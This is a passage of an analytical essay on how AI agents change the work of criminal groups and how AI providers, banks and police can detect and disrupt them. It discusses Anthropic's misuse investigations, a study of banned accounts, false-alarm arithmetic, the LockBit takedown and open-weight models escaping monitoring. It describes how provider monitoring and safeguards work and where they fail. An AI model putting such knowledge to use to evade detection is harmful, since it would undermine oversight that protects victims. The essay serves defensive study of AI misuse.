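Some cybercriminals also need a person to be physically present. Coveware reports that Silent Ransom sent people posing as IT staff into law firms' offices to gain access to the firms' computers. Agents can make phone calls but cannot enter a building. The group's campaign against law firms brought in some of the largest payments Coveware saw in the second quarter of 2026. One group's methods are weak evidence that extortionists in general need physical help, and most of the attacks described earlier took place entirely online.

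Drug traffickers always have to move physical goods. The internet has made it easier for them to find customers, but Leukfeldt and colleagues found that online sellers still depended on postal companies and that important sellers often met buyers in person for larger deals. Geography also affected who could trade with whom. Many buyers and sellers lived in nearby countries, possibly because they thought sending drugs by post was too risky.

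If planning, messages and bookkeeping made up 10% of a trafficking group's work, to take an invented figure, making them ten times faster would speed up the whole by only about 10%. The share would have to be far higher for agents to change such a group as much as they could change a ransomware operation. Other machines may have a larger effect. The uncrewed boat that the Colombian navy seized would have replaced a crew, though people still had to build it, load it and collect the cocaine.

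Violence is harder still to hand over to software. An agent can send a threat, but the threat soon loses its force if nobody is willing to carry it out. A group can hire a stranger to carry out the violence, and some do, which is why Europol has a task force on young people hired for it. But a boss who used outsiders would lose the hold over his own men that the Camorra boss seems to have gained from shared violence.

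## How misuse monitoring can use the remaining barriers

An operator still needs people and payments, and these leave traces that police and banks can follow. If the operator's agents run on an AI company's computers, the company also has a record of what the agents did. The company has to find that record among those of millions of ordinary customers, and act on it without doing too much harm to innocent people.

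### From a warning sign to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the company's investigators, divides their work into six stages. They detect suspicious activity, investigate it, work out who is responsible, ban the accounts, improve the company's safeguards and share what they learn.

Detection is partly automatic. Programs called classifiers sort activity into categories to find signs of misuse, and probes look for such signs in the model's internal state while it works. Other leads come from staff, outside intelligence partners and public information. An investigator then reads the activity around the warning. A request to look for weaknesses in a company's network could come from a criminal or from someone the company hired, and the rest of the account's activity may show which.

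Investigators cannot always work out who is responsible, but they can ban an account without knowing its owner's real name. The ban interrupts the crime but leaves the operator free to try again, and the evidence behind it may be of little use to the police. Anthropic then uses what it learned to improve its classifiers and policies, and sometimes shares the case with governments, other investigators or the public.

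Safeguards can also stop some work immediately. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models now block certain requests, including requests to develop ransomware. These safeguards assess each request when it is made, while investigators can review weeks of work and connect the parts.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, summarised what each had done, and matched this activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave 13,873 observations.

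They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. An inexperienced user who created a dangerous program by accident would then score zero for lack of bad intent. Adding the factors gives that user a score above zero, but the score then measures how worrying an account is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

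The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this rise. The figures also cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and selected for study, so they do not show that the same change occurred among cybercriminals in general.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, which means it accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the other components. The number of methods an account used predicted its score about as badly. Using AI to help move through a victim's network after a break-in, and not just to prepare, was a better predictor. Only 54 accounts did this, and they averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

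The Chinese espionage campaign described earlier received the maximum score of 100, but it used only 30 methods from the catalogue. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many, and some low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out for its orchestration, meaning that its operators had built a system in which an agent linked many steps and decided what to do next. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk users more than technical skill does.

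The study supports the part about skill better than the part about orchestration. MITRE's catalogue has no category for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues could not count how many accounts used it or calculate how well it predicted the score, and they rely heavily on one exceptional case. The score also includes the model's contribution, so someone who delegates more of an attack to an agent tends to score higher almost by definition.

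A provider also needs to tell criminals from legitimate customers, but the study includes no legitimate customers for comparison. Anthropic is developing ways to detect agents that carry out attacks over many steps, but a detector based on orchestration alone would flag a lot of normal software development, because many ordinary businesses also orchestrate agents.

### Several jobs in one account

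These findings suggest that work once spread over several people may now appear in one account, though Guru and colleagues did not test this inference. In a conventional ransomware group, the coder, the attacker and the analyst may use separate computers, so investigators who seize one learn mostly about one job. An operator who gives all three jobs to the same provider's agents leaves evidence of the whole operation with that provider.

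For example, most of the tasks the agent did for the criminal who extorted 17 organisations resemble legitimate work, since security testers look for weaknesses and accountants read financial records. But very few legitimate customers combine breaking into an organisation, estimating how much it can pay and writing it a demand for money.

The remaining barriers to coordination could make misuse easier to recognize. An operator who needs mules has to recruit, instruct and pay them, and may ask the same agent to write the messages. A job advertisement or instructions for a courier are weak evidence on their own, because legitimate companies routinely write them, but they are much stronger evidence in an account that also contains stolen data.

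The inference would be wrong if most operators used separate accounts for the jobs or dealt with people themselves. Providers could test it by counting how often each combination of jobs appears in banned accounts and in a random sample of legitimate ones.

### Searching for 100 accounts among 10 million

Combinations matter because malicious accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 100 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, which sounds excellent. It finds 90 malicious accounts, but 0.1% of the 9,999,900 legitimate accounts is about 10,000. The share of flagged accounts that are malicious is:

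90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

If the provider banned every flagged account, it would cut off about 111 innocent customers for each criminal. If an investigator spent half an hour on each account instead, the work would take about 5,000 hours, or more than two years for one full-time employee.

Suppose the provider adds a second signal that catches 70% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. This signal is worse than the first in both respects. But if the two signals are independent and the provider considers only accounts that both flag, 63 malicious accounts and about 100 legitimate ones remain. An investigator could review them all in about 80 hours.

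The second signal helps much less if it tends to flag the same innocent accounts as the first. If both react to ordinary security testing, for example, the second might flag 30% of the innocent accounts that the first flagged. The provider would then have 3,000 false alarms.

| Accounts the provider reviews | Malicious | Innocent | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first signal | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
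| Flagged by both, with independent errors | 63 | 100 | 39% |
| Flagged by both, with overlapping errors | 63 | 3,000 | 2% |
| Flagged by either, with independent errors | 97 | 110,000 | 0.1% |

These invented numbers show why a mediocre signal about something new can be more useful than another good signal about code. Evidence that an account's owner is negotiating with victims or recruiting mules might be such a signal. However, if the provider requires both signals, it misses 37 malicious accounts instead of 10. The provider might therefore investigate accounts with both signals first, without treating the rest as cleared.

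### Who pays for false alarms

False alarms will fall more often on security workers, who look for the same weaknesses as criminals and write some of the same programs. If security workers held 100,000 of the 10 million accounts and all of the first detector's false alarms were among them, the detector would flag one in ten of them. Banning those workers would leave companies less well defended, while some attackers would still have their own agents.

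Anthropic's safeguards send requests that could serve either attack or defence through its Cyber Verification Program, so that defenders can keep using its models. This should help employees of established security companies, but students and independent researchers may find it harder to prove what they do. A real job in security also does not prove that someone is honest, since some cybersecurity professionals became BlackCat affiliates.

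Monitoring also affects customers who have nothing to do with security. To look for combinations of work, a provider has to keep records over time and connect them, and those records can include medical questions, legal disputes and business plans. Software can do the first check, so that investigators read only the accounts that several signals flag. In the example, this reduces the number of accounts they read from about 10,090 to 163, but customers still have to accept that software examines everything they write.

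Velasco and colleagues want governments to require AI platforms to be more transparent, report illegal content and cooperate with the authorities. If the reporting duty covered every automatic warning, police would receive the names of thousands of innocent people along with those of a few criminals. A duty to report only cases that an investigator had confirmed would be much more useful to the police.

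### Payments and mule accounts

Banks and payment companies can act against an operation without knowing whether an agent took part in it. Cash-out still usually needs people or accounts that pass identity checks, so a bank can interrupt a crime by closing a mule's account, however capable the operator's coding agent is. The closure may also make the organiser suspect that the mule has stolen the money. The dating-app studio took its customers' money through outside payment companies, which could have stopped the fraud whichever AI model wrote the messages.

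Bank records could also be a good second signal for an AI provider, since whether a bank wrongly flags someone probably has little to do with whether they write security software. But the two companies would have to establish that they were looking at the same person, which means sharing information about customers who may be innocent. More modestly, a provider could warn a bank about a mule account that appears in a case of misuse the provider has already confirmed.

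Police can also try to reduce the supply of criminal partners. Lusthaus recommends helping police in the countries where offenders cluster, and giving talented young people there a route into legitimate technology jobs. Britain and the Netherlands already run programmes to divert young hackers from crime, and a network led by the Dutch police includes forces from 26 countries. These programmes target technical talent, but if agents shift criminals' demand from coders to money mules, programmes for teenagers whom recruiters approach about their bank accounts may become more important.

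### Making criminal markets less reliable

Lusthaus also recommends attacking the institutions that let criminals trade with strangers, such as forums' systems for rating sellers and settling disputes. He credits these institutions with the growth of cybercrime, so he expects that damaging them would shrink it. The retreat into small groups after DarkMarket fits this view. But he describes the view as a hypothesis that "needs to be tested further", and he leaves open which institutions to attack and how.

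*Cooperation and distrust in extra-legal networks* (Sebagh, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2022) discusses attacks on sellers' reputations, such as leaving false feedback about them or creating fake sellers who build up a good record and then cheat their customers. In 2021 the researchers published a laboratory experiment that recreated an online market. According to the University of Oxford, it tested whether these methods changed prices and quality and whether they disrupted trust between traders. Sebagh and colleagues treat the experiment as a pilot, so it is better evidence that researchers can study these methods than of what effects the methods have.

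Some of the same researchers have since run a larger experiment, reported in *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 392 people online and divided them into markets of three sellers and four buyers. Over 20 rounds, the sellers decided what to produce and what to advertise, and they could lie in their advertisements. Buyers saw a seller's past ratings before they bought and gave a rating afterwards.

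In some markets, each purchase had a 20% chance of never reaching the buyer, who was not told why. A real equivalent would be a bank cancelling stolen card numbers after a criminal has bought them. In other markets, each rating had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. A third set had both problems, and a fourth had neither.

Failed deliveries did far more damage than false ratings. In the last ten rounds, market efficiency, meaning the share of the possible gains from trade that people achieved, was 70% lower with failed deliveries than in undisturbed markets. Sales fell by only 18%, but efficiency fell further because goods that never arrived had still cost something to produce. The drop in efficiency remained significant after Gallo and colleagues allowed for the direct effect of the lost goods, because buyers also became less willing to buy. False ratings had no effect on efficiency.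 Gallo and colleagues suggest this was because buyers relied on their own experience and returned to sellers who had treated them well.

The failed deliveries also raised the largest seller's share of sales to 59%, compared with 41% in undisturbed markets. Small sellers were more likely to disappoint all their customers in a round, because a seller with one sale has a 20% chance of losing it, while a seller with two has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of losing both. On a real forum, the same effect could make one criminal more powerful, though police might find a single large seller easier to investigate.

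The volunteers were not criminals, and a market with three sellers is much smaller than a forum. Criminals who lose one supplier can also look elsewhere. Still, the experiment used random assignment, so it is stronger evidence than the history of DarkMarket that failed deliveries caused the damage.

AI providers may already do something similar when they ban accounts that criminals have resold. The buyer loses access and may blame the reseller, as Darkode's members blamed sellers when they paid and received nothing. A ban could then damage the reseller's reputation as well as stop the user. Nobody has tested this, and the experiment suggests that bans might also drive customers towards the largest reseller.

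Gallo and colleagues raise an ethical problem with this approach. Police who disrupt a market without closing it may reduce total harm, but they also let some crimes continue that closing it might have prevented.

### How police turned LockBit's affiliates against it

In February 2024 an international police operation attacked both LockBit's computers and its reputation. The National Crime Agency, which led Britain's part in it, says investigators infiltrated the group's systems, took control of them and locked the criminals out. They obtained the source code and information on 194 affiliates. They also took over the website where LockBit published victims' data and used it to publish information about LockBit.

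TechTarget reported that affiliates who tried to log in found a message addressed to them personally. Police also posted a claim that the group's leader, who called himself LockBitSupp, "has engaged with law enforcement". According to an article on Vulners, longtime LockBit observers thought this was meant to make affiliates distrust him. Affiliates had no easy way to check the claim, and it gave them a reason to leave even if they thought it was probably false.

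Trend Micro notes that two of the main criminal forums had banned LockBitSupp for his behaviour, so he could not use them to reassure his affiliates. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that the police named and sanctioned him in May.

Figures released at the same time made the business look less attractive. The Hacker News (2024) reports that 75 of the 194 affiliates had never negotiated with victims, and that 39 of the 119 who had begun negotiations apparently never received a ransom. About 59% of the affiliates had therefore apparently earned nothing from ransoms. Would-be affiliates rarely see such figures, because a group has strong reason to publicize only its successes.

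LockBit's active affiliates fell from 194 to 69 and its monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73%, according to agency figures in GBHackers (2024). Other countries reported similar reductions, according to Security Affairs. LockBit tried to look busier than it was by listing old victims and taking credit for attacks that used other groups' ransomware. Judging by data from its later relaunch, it was also paid much less often than before.

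Trend Micro researchers quoted by Duo think the damage to LockBit's business model mattered more than the technical takedown. They may be right, but the two effects cannot be separated on this evidence, because the group lost its servers, source code and reputation in the same operation. Most of the figures also come from an agency judging its own success.

Symantec's count of ransomware attacks by all groups also rose slightly in 2024, despite LockBit's decline. Trend Micro's researchers expected affiliates to move to other groups, and the rise is consistent with that. Spreading distrust of one group may do limited good if its members still trust another.

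Studies of other police operations give mixed results. AlphaGalileo's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks?* describes research that combined Dutch police intelligence with computer models and found that criminal networks can respond to disruption by becoming less visible while staying as active or becoming more so. The University of Cambridge reports an older study of websites that sell cheap attacks designed to overload other websites. Arrests reduced these attacks only briefly, while closing the infrastructure and sending targeted messages were associated with longer reductions. Buyers of a cheap service may be easier to discourage than professional ransomware affiliates.

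### Fewer informants and a new witness

LockBit was vulnerable to this kind of operation because it needed affiliates, whom the police could turn against it. An operator who works with AI agents and two old friends has far fewer associates who might become suspicious, leak messages or accept a deal after an arrest. Replacing affiliates with AI agents could therefore weaken one of the most effective methods police have used against cybercrime groups.

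Hosted AI partly makes up for this by adding the provider as a witness. Suppose each human partner has an independent 3% chance of giving the police useful evidence. The chance that at least one does is about 22% with eight partners and 9% with three. To restore the 22% chance with three partners, the provider would have to detect the operator and give the police useful evidence in about 14% of cases. Nobody knows whether the real figure is higher or lower, and a ban without useful evidence for the police would not count towards it.

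Accomplices and providers also know different things. An accomplice may know an operator's face, real name and plans, including anything they discussed in person. A provider may have an exact record of what the agent did, but only a false name for the person who gave the instructions. But a provider may notice an attack in progress and warn the victim, while an accomplice often talks only after an arrest. The provider can also see many unrelated operations at once, which few informants can.

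Providers and police could adapt the LockBit approach by making operators less sure of their tools. They could publicise findings such as those about Xanthorox, the supposedly private criminal chatbot, so that customers know a seller may be lying and somebody else may have their records. Reports of banned accounts can also make operators doubt their tools, though both kinds of publicity may persuade some operators to switch to models that nobody monitors.

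### The limits of monitoring

A provider sees only what customers do on its own models. If an operation uses several companies' models, each company may see one ordinary-looking part of it and lose the advantage of combining signals. Anthropic shares technical evidence and investigators' findings with partners in government and industry, which can help connect the parts. More sharing would help find more of these operations, but it would also spread information about more innocent customers.

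Companies choose which cases to publish, so it is hard to judge how well any of this works. Even the 832-account study does not report how many bans were mistakes. To compare providers, outsiders would need to know how many accounts each one investigated and banned, how many users successfully appealed, and how many cases it passed to the police.

Developers cannot monitor an open-weight model once someone downloads it and runs it privately. In October 2026, Lee and Barry (2026) compared the cyber capabilities of open and closed models for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap across all kinds of tasks at four months in the first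 months of 2026.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate with its own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Open models were also cheaper. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $46 with an open model of roughly similar ability. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show how either kind of model would perform against a well-protected company.

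The gap between open and closed models has since stayed about the same, while open models have improved. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese model, whose files became available in November, with a closed model from June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest.

An ability that only monitored models have today may therefore be available without monitoring in about half a year. AISI regards this delay as time for defenders to prepare. Criminals who want the best agent will still have to use a monitored one, but many don't need the best. Someone running an extortion scheme can use an open model once it does a coder's job well enough for the scheme.

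For now, the difficulty of running open models keeps many hackers on ChatGPT and Claude. If open models become easier to run, AI providers will see less of what criminals do, and investigators will have to rely more on banks, victims and the criminals' remaining human partners. A downloaded model does not give its operator a bank account or a courier, so measures against mules and payment channels would work as well as before.
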